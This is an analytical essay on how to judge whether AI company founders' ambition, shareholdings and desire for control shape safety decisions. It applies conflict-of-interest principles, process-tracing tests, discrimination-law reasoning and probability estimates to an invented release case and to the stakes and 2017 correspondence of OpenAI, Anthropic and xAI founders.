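# Founder motives and safety decisions at AI companies: how to judge whether ambition and incentives shape them

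## What does it mean to say that a founder's ambition shapes safety decisions?

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and founders still lead the five discussed here. They decide, or help decide, how long to test a new model, what safeguards to give it and when to release it. Critics, rivals and former colleagues often explain those decisions by what the leader wants, usually money, control or a place in history. If one person's ambition is causing poor safety decisions, a different leader might make better ones, but replacing the leader would achieve little if anyone in that position would do the same with rivals close behind.

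OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Two of its co-founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, are its chief executive and president. Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. Dario is its chief executive and Daniela is its president. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind, sold it to Google and now runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who later fell out with Altman, started xAI in 2023. It merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in early 2026. It took the name SpaceXAI that July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook and heads its parent company, Meta, which also develops AI models.

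In the October 2026 Axios article *How to think about the AI gods*, VandeHei (2026) assumes that knowing what motivates Amodei, Altman and Hassabis helps to explain their business strategies. The article condenses the journalist Kevin Roose's portraits of the three men, drawing on interviews and on Roose's *The AGI Chronicles* (2026), a book about the race to build superhuman AI. In VandeHei's view, Amodei thinks he is building the equivalent of the atomic bomb and "must get there before the reckless do"; Altman wants "the biggest, fastest, at almost any cost", though to what end is a mystery; and Hassabis is a scientist "forced to sprint in a race he didn't want".

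These lines have some evidence behind them. Amodei used to give new employees a history of the atomic bomb, and has likened himself to Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived the nuclear chain reaction, helped start the American bomb project and then fought to restrain the weapon's use. This is decent evidence of what Amodei believes, but much weaker evidence of why Anthropic released a given model in a given month, and no evidence of whether an earlier release did harm. VandeHei admits that he cannot name Altman's purpose, yet "at almost any cost" is a strong claim about the trade-offs Altman makes, and one could check it only decision by decision. The line on Hassabis describes competitive pressure more than a motive, since any leader would feel pushed to move fast when rivals may get ahead.

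### Five claims in one sentence

A safety decision, as the term is used here, is a choice about testing, safeguards, release, delay or pause of an AI model, or about the staff and computing power that a company gives to safety work. Someone who says that a founder's ambition made such a decision worse is asserting five things:

1. The leader had something to gain.
2. The leader wanted it.
3. The want influenced the decision.
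4. Without the want, the decision would have been different.
5. The difference made the outcome less safe.

An invented case shows how much these differ. A company has a new model ready on 1 June. Its safety team asks for four more weeks to find out how much the model helps people write malicious software. A rival plans to release a similar model on 10 June, and the company hopes to go public in the autumn. The chief executive, who founded the company and owns a large part of it, releases the model on 3 June.

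The founder's shareholding and the plan to list the company are documented, and they show that she had something to gain. But a model that helped criminals shut down a hospital could ruin both the listing and her reputation. An observer has to judge whether her potential gain outweighed that risk when she made the decision, and the two may have been close.

A founder can stand to gain from a decision without wanting the gain. Two founders with identical shareholdings can care about them very differently, and one may have promised to give the money away. Evidence of what a founder wanted would be more personal, such as a private message in which she writes that she cannot bear to come second again, or a record of earlier choices between money and something else.

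Even if the founder badly wanted to win, she may have decided on other grounds. For example, the head of the safety team may have told her that the remaining tests would add little. An investigator would check whether she heard that estimate before setting the release date, or set the date first and then looked for an estimate to support it.

Showing that the wish changed the date is harder still. Without her shares and her pride, she would still have faced most of the pressure, from the rival's release, the investors and the employees who also hold shares. If any chief executive in her position would have released on 3 June, her ambition influenced the decision but made no difference to the outcome. It may also have made a partial difference, if a less ambitious leader would have granted two of the four weeks. The answer depends on whether the comparison is with the same leader without the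 shares or with a different leader, and accusers rarely specify which they mean. It also depends on who else had a say in the decision, which varies from company to company.

Finally, the outcome depends on what the tests would have found and what the rival would have done. If the extra tests had a one-in-five chance of finding a serious flaw, and the company would have fixed it, then the early release raised the risk, even if nobody ever came to harm. If the tests would only have repeated earlier ones, she lost nothing by skipping them. And if the rival's model had weaker safeguards and would have taken the same customers, releasing first might even have reduced the harm. As the Szilard comparison suggests, this last argument appeals to leaders who believe they are more careful than their competitors. It may be right in some cases, but it is also what an ambitious person would like to be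 true.

Suppose an observer is 99% sure that the founder stood to gain, 90% sure that she wanted the gain if so, and 60% sure that this desire influenced her if she had it. The observer then sees a 50% chance that the influence changed the date, and a 50% chance that the changed date raised the risk. Each step is at least as likely as not, but the probability that all five are true is 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 13%.

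Critics can fairly reply that they seldom care about just one release. The gain and the wish carry over from each decision to the next. If she faces ten such decisions, and the last three odds apply afresh each time, the chance that her ambition made at least one of them less safe is 0.99 × 0.9 × (1 − 0.85¹⁰), or about 72%. This estimate is too high, because the decisions are not independent. A leader who resists temptation once is more likely to resist it again. Still, a general suspicion of a leader can be reasonable even when each particular accusation is probably wrong.

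All five claims can also be true when ambition makes a founder more cautious. A founder who wants to be remembered as the careful one might grant the four weeks for that reason alone.

### Motives, incentives and conflicts of interest

An incentive is what a person gains or loses from a choice, such as shares, votes or standing among peers. A motive is the desire the person acts on. Outsiders can often find an incentive in a contract or company filing, but they have to infer a motive from what the person says and does, and the same person's words may support opposite inferences.

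*The St. Louisan Who Could Rule the World*, a profile of Altman in *The Common Reader*, a magazine of Washington University in St. Louis, repeats a story from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* in which Altman, on stage, recommended a book about Napoleon's mind and spoke with admiration of how Napoleon built a system to control people. It also quotes Altman's wish that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, be "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". Neither remark settles what motivates him, because a hostile reader can treat the first as the real Altman and the second as public relations, while a friendly reader can take the first as the sort of thing people say about a book they enjoyed.

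People can also easily mistake skill for motive. The Economist's *OpenAI's Sam Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem* recalls Paul Graham, Altman's early mentor, saying that if someone dropped Altman on an island of cannibals, he would be king within five years. Graham was describing Altman's ability. People who are good at gaining power probably tend to want it, but the remark is at best indirect evidence that Altman does.

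Medicine has dealt with this problem for longer, because drug companies pay many of the doctors who prescribe and test their products. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 report, defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence judgment about a primary one. For a doctor, the primary interest is the patient's welfare. The secondary interest may be money, but it may also be promotion or recognition. A doctor in these circumstances has a conflict whether or not they give way to it, so identifying one is not a judgment of the doctor's character. Public administration uses the term in the same way. The New Zealand Office of the Auditor-General's *The nature of conflicts of interest* states that having a conflict does not mean an official has done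 anything wrong.

The chapter also explains why rules concentrate on money. Its committee thought financial interests were "relatively more objective, fungible, and quantifiable", and so easier to regulate fairly, but it did not think money more corrupting than fame. It advised against examining motives case by case, since outsiders usually cannot establish them reliably and a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. Many professional judgments are close calls with respectable reasons on either side, so even a full review of someone's decisions might leave the motive unclear. The invented release on 3 June is one such close call.

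The definition needs adapting for AI companies, because a chief executive's first duty is not settled the way a doctor's is. A chief executive has duties to investors as well as whatever duty the company has accepted towards the public. The National Academies would call a clash between these two legitimate duties a conflict of obligation. The founder's own shares add a conflict of interest. In the invented case, she might release early because she owed it to her investors, because she would gain herself, or both, and outsiders could not tell which from the release date.

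A founder's motives are often mixed. Sincere motives can still do damage, and founders can fail to notice their own. The National Academies cite research suggesting that even small gifts may influence decisions, and can do so without the recipient's awareness. So a founder's honest denial is weaker evidence than it seems, and the size of a shareholding is a poor measure of its influence. A founder who already has several billion dollars may care little about another billion but a great deal about losing a race to a former colleague.

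AI researchers mostly use "power-seeking" to describe AI systems that acquire resources or resist control. Here it means a person's effort to gain or keep control over a company, a technology or public policy. The term describes what the person does, much of it in the open, regardless of motive. Someone who wants control for its own sake and someone who wants to keep it from worse people are both seeking power in this sense, and they may behave alike for years.

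### Accusations in both directions

Critics accuse leaders of neglecting safety to gain power or money, but also of invoking safety for the same purpose. In September 2026, after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that their own models were dangerous and called for regulation, the Associated Press asked what they had to gain. Its story, which ABC News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), pointed to the money at stake in the two companies' expected stock market listings, political goals before the American midterm elections, and the chance to set the terms of their own oversight. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, attributed calls for a slowdown to a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

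Most of this establishes that the companies had incentives. Their replies addressed later claims in the chain. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had called for regulation for several years. If those earlier calls were similar to the recent ones, it is less likely that the listing prompted the recent ones. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to a recent pause in training its most advanced models, which requires giving up more than a speech does. The last of the five claims also has to be assessed differently when the charge concerns a warning, because a warning that serves the speaker's interests may still be true, and a true warning may make people safer.

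Both families appear in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that the company itself calls dangerous, and of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its safety pledges. It calls this a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the announcement from the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organised the statement, also accuses the company of trying to "consolidate power". The signatories include people who want AI development to slow down and others who want it to go as fast as possible.

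Some of the charges concern conduct that anyone can check. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports the organisers' complaint that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills and, in February, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The claim that a wish for power lay behind this conduct is an inference. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, offered a version of it that does not require anyone at Anthropic to be lying. He warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

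The two accusations are compatible, since a company can talk about safety to win trust and then neglect it in practice. They become a problem when an accuser switches between them to fit whatever a leader does. If the accuser treats both relaxing and tightening a safeguard as proof that the leader wants power, the leader's conduct is no longer evidence, and the accuser is relying entirely on an opinion formed beforehand.

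## What evidence could show that a motive changed a decision?

People make the mistake of rejecting an argument because its author profits if others believe it. They also make the opposite mistake of ignoring that profit when the author's word is all they have to go on.

Introductory logic books use the name "circumstantial ad hominem" for a reply that attributes someone's position to self-interest instead of answering it, as Hitchcock notes in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of industrialists whose studies find that their factories' pollution is within the law. Critics may dismiss the studies as self-serving, but the measurements could still be sound.

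The philosopher Douglas Walton (2010), in *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, uses the term more narrowly, for attacks on a speaker's sincerity that point to a clash between words and conduct. If a parent tells a child not to smoke, for example, the child may reply that the parent smokes. Walton considers this reply reasonable if the child concludes that the parent may not really mean it, but a fallacy if the child concludes that smoking is harmless, because the parent's conduct doesn't weaken the evidence that smoking harms the lungs. Similarly, if a company calls its own models dangerous and keeps building them, critics can fairly doubt that it believes what it says, but they have learned nothing about whether the models are dangerous.

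Ignoring a speaker's motive is also a mistake when an argument rests on trust. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, points out that listeners normally have some reason to accept what people tell them, and that a vested interest weakens that reason. Suppose the founder who released her model on 3 June says her company's unpublished tests found nothing serious. Outsiders have only her word, and she gains if they believe her, so they can reasonably withhold belief. If she publishes the tests and independent researchers get the same results, her shareholding no longer matters to that claim. Even before she publishes, doubting her word is no reason to think the tests found something terrible.

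### Why the rules look at circumstances

Conflict-of-interest rules mostly avoid the question of motive, for the reasons the National Academies gave. Thompson had already argued in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (New England Journal of Medicine, 1993) that the rules should look at the circumstances of a decision rather than the motive behind it.

Thompson (2009) argues in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* that people should consider a doctor's financial conflicts instead of judging only the prescription, because most people affected by the decision cannot judge it, and those who can may do so only after the damage is done. This applies with some force to an AI release, since even experts may need months to learn what a model can do.

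Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, describe one way decision makers can become unaware of their own motives. People who notice that they have acted against their professed beliefs often resolve the inconsistency by changing those beliefs, since they cannot change what they did. A founder who cuts a test short for bad reasons may sincerely believe a month later that the test was never worth much.

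Thompson also grades conflicts by severity. Undue influence is more likely with a larger gain, a longer and closer tie to whoever provides it, and more freedom to decide. The conflict is more serious if the decision could do greater or more widespread harm, and if nobody independent can review it. By most of these standards, an AI founder's conflict is severe. Her fortune and reputation may depend on one company for decades, there is no settled standard for how long she must test, and a bad release could hurt people who never used the product. Thompson would measure the gain against typical income in the profession, but this measure is better suited to doctors than to billionaire founders.

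A severe conflict of interest does not establish that a motive changed a particular decision, though it can justify a safeguard without any verdict on the person. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, notes that it is difficult to prove that money swayed a specific researcher, and that the analysis shows correlations instead. In medicine, researchers can compare thousands of studies. Only a handful of companies release the most capable AI models, so finding out why a leader made a particular decision requires studying that decision closely.

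### Four tests for a single case

Political scientists also have few cases to compare when they study wars and elections. They use process tracing, which looks for evidence within a case that fits one explanation better than another. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for such evidence, which differ in whether a hypothesis must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

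One hypothesis is that the founder refused her safety team's request for four weeks because she personally wanted to be first. The rival explanation is that competitive pressure would have led any chief executive to release on 3 June.

Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes a hypothesis slightly more or less plausible, and several pieces of it can add up. Suppose the founder told an interviewer in March that she hates coming second. Ambitious people probably say this more often than others, but plenty of chief executives who would have waited for the tests say it too.

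A hoop test is one that a hypothesis must pass to remain plausible. If the founder's ambition led her to choose the release date, she must have been involved in choosing it. Minutes might show that her deputy decided on 3 June while she was in hospital and out of contact. The accusation would then fail, unless her critics could show that the deputy was trying to please her. If she did approve the date, the accusation remains possible but gains little support, because nearly every chief executive approves release dates.

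A smoking gun is enough to confirm a hypothesis. Suppose the founder writes to a friend on 1 June that her investors would be happy with July, but that she will not let her old colleague beat her again. It is hard to think of an innocent reading. But most people never write such a message, so not finding one weakens the accusation only somewhat.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Collier notes that single pieces of evidence rarely do this, but a combination may. Suppose the rival announces on 1 June that its model will not be ready until September. The founder's investors and board tell her they prefer to wait, and the head of safety repeats in writing that the four weeks matter. She releases on 3 June anyway, having sent the message to her friend. The rival's delay removes most of the competitive pressure, and the investors' preference rules out the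 argument that she owed them the release. The safety memo makes it hard to argue that she thought the tests were pointless. Together, this evidence leaves her wish to be first as about the only explanation.

The strength of a clue depends on what the investigator already knows. Collier's running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer dies carrying an odd surgical knife. If nobody would carry such a knife without meaning to hurt the horse, it is a smoking gun for the theory that the trainer planned to do so. If the knife is only a little unusual, it is a straw in the wind. Similarly, a founder's insistence on choosing the release date herself is unremarkable if chief executives at her company always do so, but needs explaining if a committee chose every earlier date.

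Holmes also learns of some lame sheep, and infers that the trainer lamed them for practice. The sheep had nothing to do with the trainer's death, but they are the sort of thing we would expect if Holmes's theory were right. Likewise, if a wish to be first drives the founder, we should see signs of it outside safety decisions too, for instance in quarrels over whose name goes first on a research paper.

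In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends two improvements that later scholars made. The first is to recognize that rival explanations can both be true. Ambition and competitive pressure, for example, can act on the same founder at the same time. The second is to use probabilities to treat the tests as matters of degree.

### How courts look for a hidden reason

Employers seldom admit to discrimination, so American courts needed a way to decide such cases without an admission. The standard procedure comes from the Supreme Court's decision in *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in general layoffs in 1964. He then joined a protest in which drivers stalled their cars on the roads to the plant during the morning rush. When the company advertised for mechanics in July 1965, Green applied.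 The company turned him down, citing his part in the protests. Green said it had rejected him because of his race and his civil rights work.

The Court set out three steps. First, the applicant must show that he belongs to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified for an open job, and that the employer rejected him and kept looking for people with his qualifications. The employer must then give a legitimate reason for the rejection. If it does, the applicant can try to prove that this reason is a pretext. The US Supreme Court restated the standard of proof in a later case as a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not.

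The justices accepted the protest as a legitimate reason not to rehire Green, since nothing in the law obliges a company to rehire someone who deliberately blocked its gates. They sent the case back so that Green could try to show that this reason was a pretext. They wrote that it would be especially relevant if the company had kept or rehired white employees who did something equally serious. Statistics on the company's hiring might also help, they added, but a general pattern may not settle an individual decision.

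The procedure in this rule also works well for judging the release date of an AI model, though no court would apply it there. A critic shows that the founder stood to gain, and that she refused when her safety team asked for four more weeks. She answers that a rival was about to release. The critic then looks for a comparable case, and might find that a year earlier, with a rival just as close, she agreed at once when the team asked for four more weeks on a model for scheduling deliveries. That model was, if anything, less dangerous, but launching it first would have brought her little recognition. Her stated reason now looks weak, because it applied equally to both models and she acted on it only once.

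Even if a critic shows that a founder's explanation is false, the true reason is still unknown. The founder might be hiding a craving for glory, but she might equally be hiding that the company is running out of cash.

American law also distinguishes two meanings of "because". Since 1991, a worker can prove race discrimination by showing that race was a motivating factor in a decision, even if other factors contributed. If the employer then proves that it would have made the same decision anyway, the worker cannot collect damages or get the job. For some other claims, such as age discrimination, the worker has to prove that the employer would not have acted as it did without the forbidden motive, which lawyers call but-for cause.

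Ambition was a motivating factor if it influenced the founder's decision, and a but-for cause if she would have chosen a different release date without it. A decision can have several but-for causes. If the founder would have waited had she cared less about being first, and would also have waited had the rival been months behind, then her ambition and the competition both caused the release, and there is no point in arguing about which was the real reason.

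### A worked example with probabilities

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change an observer's view. It is the probability of the evidence if one explanation is true, divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. The observer multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio to get the new odds.

Suppose an observer thinks two explanations of a founder's behavior are equally likely: she acts partly from personal ambition, on top of the competitive pressure that everyone in her position feels, or she responds to that pressure alone. The observer then learns that she launched a model just before a rival's launch. Assume the probability of such a launch is 0.8 if she is also ambitious and 0.7 if she responds to competitive pressure alone. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, which raises the probability of ambition from 50% to about 53%.

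The observer then learns that the founder enlarged her own authority at the company's expense. She accepted worse terms from investors, for instance, in return for the right to appoint most of the directors. Say that the probability of this is 0.3 for an ambitious founder and 0.03 for one who only feels the competition, since a company in a close race has little reason to pay extra for its leader's control. The ratio is 10, and the two pieces of evidence together give

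(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.03) = 0.24 / 0.261, or about 92%.

These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them. If founders often take such terms for innocent reasons, such as fear of a hostile takeover, the 0.03 might be 0.15, and the result would fall to about 70%. With the original figures, an observer who began with a 10% suspicion instead of 50% would end at about 56%. Two people who agree about everything the founder did can therefore still disagree about her motives, but they can find out which number they disagree on.

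Multiplying the ratios also requires the pieces of evidence to be independent, which means that, under either explanation, one piece doesn't make another more likely. Suppose three newspapers report that a founder is obsessed with beating a rival, and each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the reports are independent, they take even odds to 27 to 1, or a probability of 96%. If all three reporters relied on the same former employee, the reports count as one, and the odds are only 3 to 1, or 75%.

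The change in authority is evidence about the founder's ambition, but not yet about safety. A founder who takes control of the board might use it to overrule the safety team or to protect the team from impatient investors. In the earlier calculation about the 3 June release, the observer gave the whole accusation a probability of about 13%, despite being 90% sure that the founder wanted the gain. Complete certainty that she wanted it would raise the total only to about 15%, so critics gain little by collecting more proof that a leader loves power. If the observer also became certain that this desire influenced her decision, the total would still be only about 25%, because of the remaining doubts about the date and the risk.

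### Which decisions are worth studying

The launch shifted the observer's estimate by about three percentage points, and the change in authority shifted it by almost forty. Launching before the rival increased the founder's influence and the company's profit, and it also served the stated mission if she believed her model was the safer one, so she would probably have launched whatever she cared about most. Enlarging her authority at the company's expense made sense mainly if she cared about authority. Decisions are informative about motive when the leader's control, the company's profit and the stated mission favor different choices.

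| A leader's choice | Leader's control | Company's profit | Stated safety mission | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches a week before a rival | Gains | Gains | Arguable either way | Very little |
| Accepts worse investment terms to keep a majority of votes | Gains | Loses | Little direct effect | Puts control above money |
| Delays a profitable model after a worrying test | Little effect | Loses | Gains | Puts safety above money, unless a scandal would have cost more |
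| Gives an independent committee a binding veto over releases | Loses | May lose | Gains | Puts safety above control |
| Sells to a firm that will replace the leader and cut testing | Loses | Gains | Loses | Puts money above both |

Ambition is harder to distinguish from commitment to the mission when a founder thinks the mission depends on her personally. If she believes that worse people will take over once she loses control, she will always see keeping control as serving the mission. The independent committee is a useful case because it would let someone else protect the mission. If she refuses to share authority even with people whose judgment on safety she has praised, her conduct is harder to explain by the mission alone.

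The sacrifice also has to be real for the person who makes it. A billionaire who gives up a hundred million dollars may not notice the loss. Someone who gives away shares but keeps the votes has given up money but not control. And a delay just before a stock market listing may improve the company's reputation enough to make up for the lost sales.

### How far to trust each kind of evidence

Private documents from the time of a decision, such as the journal Greg Brockman kept in OpenAI's early years, are usually the best evidence. Their writers did not yet know how things would turn out and often were not writing for the public. The documents can also establish the order of events. But people posture and vent in private too, and what they write may reflect a passing mood.

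The next kind of evidence is what a leader gives up for a decision. Sacrifices are harder to fake than words, but they rarely show which of several possible reasons the leader had. An action and a private document from the same week make a much stronger case when they agree than either does alone.

Sworn testimony ranks third. A witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, and the other side's lawyers can test the story. In May 2026 a court heard such testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. As Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, Murati said that Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she said no. Her testimony is direct evidence of what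 one colleague remembered and believed. It bears on Altman's candour and on how OpenAI handled a review, but his reason for making the statement still has to be inferred.

Murati now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab. Elon Musk, who brought the lawsuit, had also founded a competitor. He sought $134 billion in damages and OpenAI's return to a nonprofit structure (Legum, 2026, *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk*). The jury rejected the suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the case was about OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins, so the verdict does not show whether Murati was right about the safety board.

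Most people who know enough to describe how an AI founder makes decisions work for the founder, own shares in the company or have left for a competitor. Ignoring everyone with a stake would therefore leave almost no witnesses. It makes more sense to look for confirmation from someone with opposing interests, and to give extra weight to anything witnesses say against their own interest. For example, praise for the founder's caution is more persuasive from a rival than from the founder's own staff.

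Anonymous accounts are weaker because readers cannot tell what the source stands to gain, or whether two sources are the same person. They are much stronger if the reporter has seen documents, or if people on opposite sides of a dispute tell the same story. A leader's own later explanation is usually the weakest evidence, since the leader has had time to learn which version sounds best and perhaps to start believing it. An admission that damages the leader is an exception. Personality measures, which researchers have tried on executives in other industries, may help show what a leader tends to want, but they are unlikely to show why the leader released a model on a given day.

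This ranking is rough, and selective disclosure can change it. In a lawsuit, each side quotes the messages that help its case, and a company decides which of its safety reports to publish. Suppose an executive with no unusual appetite for power writes 10,000 messages, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of sounding power-hungry when quoted alone. The chance that an opposing lawyer can find at least one is over 99%. Such a message is therefore very weak evidence of ambition, even if it is genuine and was written at the time. It is easier to judge with the surrounding messages and a rough idea of how many the lawyer could choose from.

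Hindsight distorts all of these sources. Suppose the tests that the founder skipped had a one-in-five chance of finding a serious flaw. Four times out of five there was no such flaw to find and she looks decisive, but the fifth time she looks reckless, although she made the same choice for the same reasons. A fair investigator would write down what the founder knew on 3 June and judge her on that. Outcomes also affect what witnesses remember. After a disaster, a colleague who raised a mild doubt in June may honestly recall a furious argument, and only a memo from 2 June could show how strongly anyone objected before the release.

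## What do AI company founders want, on the evidence of their stakes and private papers?

Greg Brockman owns a stake in OpenAI worth nearly $30 billion, while Sam Altman, who runs the company, owns no shares in it directly. The two have been close allies for most of OpenAI's history, though they should often disagree about how fast to move if shareholdings are a good guide to what founders want. Either the money matters less to Brockman than its size suggests, or Altman wants something else that makes him favor a similar pace.

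### What the leaders own

In an interview that Vanity Fair recorded in September 2026, Altman said he has only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" to OpenAI, through an old investment by Y Combinator, the start-up investor he once ran (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*). He now thinks he should have taken shares, because most people don't see the world the way he did and going without them had destroyed trust. He said money used to motivate him a great deal, but there is no more "stuff" he wants. When the interviewer asked whether he does the job for power, Altman said this "would be closer to true". He added that no other job seemed to him as interesting or influential, and that he hoped to leave a mark.

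The remark is unflattering to Altman, which makes it more credible than most of what chief executives say about themselves. But he called power "closer" just after ruling out money, so the word only means closer than money. People who want a large effect on the world for unselfish reasons could say the same thing.

Altman's conduct is better evidence. He went without a stake like Brockman's, which would have made him tens of billions of dollars. How much we can infer from this depends on when he made the choice. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no shares, and when it added a for-profit arm in 2019, shares in that arm were unlikely to pay off. The sacrifice became enormous only later, and he says he would not make it again. He has also invested in many other technology companies, so he still has a financial interest in the industry.

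The stakes at Anthropic are easier to establish, because the company had to publish them before it listed its shares in November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026, *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*) calculated from the company's filing that each of the seven founders owned about 240 million shares, or roughly 1.4% of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, had the sixth-largest stake of the seven, although a founder who leads the company usually takes a larger share than the others. The nearly equal split is some evidence that Amodei did not put his own wealth first, though he may also have needed to offer it to persuade six talented colleagues to leave OpenAI with him.

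Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, put each founder's holding at about $20 billion on the day after the listing, when the shares traded at around $85. Each founder had also sold about 3.38 million shares in the offering, for about $280 million. All seven have pledged to give 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes, which would leave each with about $4 billion in shares at that price.

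Each $10 rise in Anthropic's share price is worth about $2.4 billion to each founder. If a release raised the price that much, a founder who had pledged to give away 80% would still keep $480 million, more than almost anyone else would gain. The pledge may weaken a founder's wish for a higher share price less than it reduces their personal gain, because someone who plans to give a fortune to causes they care about has good reason to want a larger one.

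The other three leaders' fortunes depend less on AI models alone. Elon Musk's AI business is now part of SpaceX, which also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, and much of the rest of his fortune is in the carmaker Tesla. Mark Zuckerberg's wealth is mostly Meta stock, and Meta earns most of its money from advertising. Demis Hassabis sold DeepMind in 2014 and has been a Google employee since, without a founder's stake in the parent company. If the size of their financial incentives determined how careful leaders were, Hassabis would be the most careful of those discussed here, and Brockman and the Anthropic founders would be among the least. Few observers would rank them that way, although few have good evidence for their own ranking.

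### Giving away money and keeping votes

Noam Wasserman, who studied start-ups at Harvard Business School, argued in *The Founder's Dilemma* (Harvard Business Review, 2008) that founders usually have to choose between being "rich" and being "king". A growing company needs investors, co-founders and experienced managers, who want shares and a say in decisions. Founders who grant both tend to end up with a small part of a valuable company, while those who refuse tend to stay in charge of a less valuable one. In a later study of 6,130 American start-ups, Wasserman found that companies were worth roughly a fifth less if the founder still controlled the board, and roughly a fifth less again if the founder was also still chief executive. The causation may partly run the other way, because founders can more easily keep control of companies that nobody else wants to run.

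The Anthropic founders have promised to give away most of their shares but have kept their votes, which illustrates Wasserman's distinction between wealth and control unusually well. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the seven founders set up holds a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally but no economic rights.

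Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, calculated that a founder could give away 98% of the ordinary voting shares he or she held at the listing, far more than the promised 80%, and still help decide how to cast the special share's votes. This is because a founder keeps a say over the special share as long as he or she retains 2% of those ordinary shares. Sataua also notes that the pledges are voluntary and revocable, and that their timing and recipients are undecided.

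Dario Amodei has already given away some of his shares. Lichtenberg found that about 4.6 million of the shares listed under Amodei's name sit in donor-advised funds, which can pay out only to charity. Amodei no longer owns these shares but still votes them under proxy agreements. At $85 a share, they are worth about $390 million. The gift is stronger evidence than the pledge because he cannot take it back, but it is only about 2% of the total under his name.

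A critic could fairly conclude that the founders care more about control than about money, because they put their votes in writing but left their donations voluntary. But people who feared that ordinary shareholders would put profit ahead of safety would also want those votes. The founders also let an outside trust elect most of the directors, which someone who wanted control above all else would be unlikely to do. The structure is some evidence that the founders strongly want control, but it doesn't show why they want it.

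### What Musk asked for in 2017

OpenAI's founders argued about money and control in 2017, and Musk's later lawsuit made much of the argument public. By that summer they had concluded that a nonprofit could not raise enough for the computers they needed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and OpenAI's leading scientist, thought they could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, with less than $10 billion of hardware. Donations had raised nowhere near that much, and Musk had given most of the cash. He and the other founders began to discuss a for-profit company.

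OpenAI (2024) published many of the emails and messages from that negotiation. In early September Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between, told Brockman that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about owning 50 to 60% of the new company. About a week later Musk proposed a board with four directors appointed by him and three seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company".

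OpenAI's own summary of the email quotes those words but leaves out what follows in Musk's sentence: "but this will change quickly". He went on to describe a board that would grow to twelve or sixteen people, on which he would have a quarter of the influence, and called this his minimum. That is a lot of power for one person to have over a technology he considered dangerous, but it is less than the "absolute control" that OpenAI accuses him of demanding. His colleagues, however, doubted that he would give up control once he had it.

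Public accounts of Musk's reasons come mostly from his opponents. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to one of his court filings, says that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars and that he insisted on full control because he had suffered from not having it before. It adds that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. OpenAI wrote this more than eight years after the events, during a lawsuit, so it deserves less weight than the emails.

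Musk broke off the talks when the others objected to his terms. After OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it offered him shares several times, and he declined. He may have refused because he could not control the company, as one of Wasserman's kings would, or because he thought the shares were worthless. The second explanation is plausible if he believed his own estimate from December 2018 that, without dramatic change, OpenAI's chance of being relevant next to Google was zero, "Not 1%".

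### The "Honest Thoughts" email

On 20 September 2017, with a deal close, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which he and Brockman had both signed. They told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had assured them that he did not want this, but after watching him negotiate, they no longer believed him. For example, he had told them that he hated being a chief executive, but also that he needed the title so that everyone would know he was in charge.

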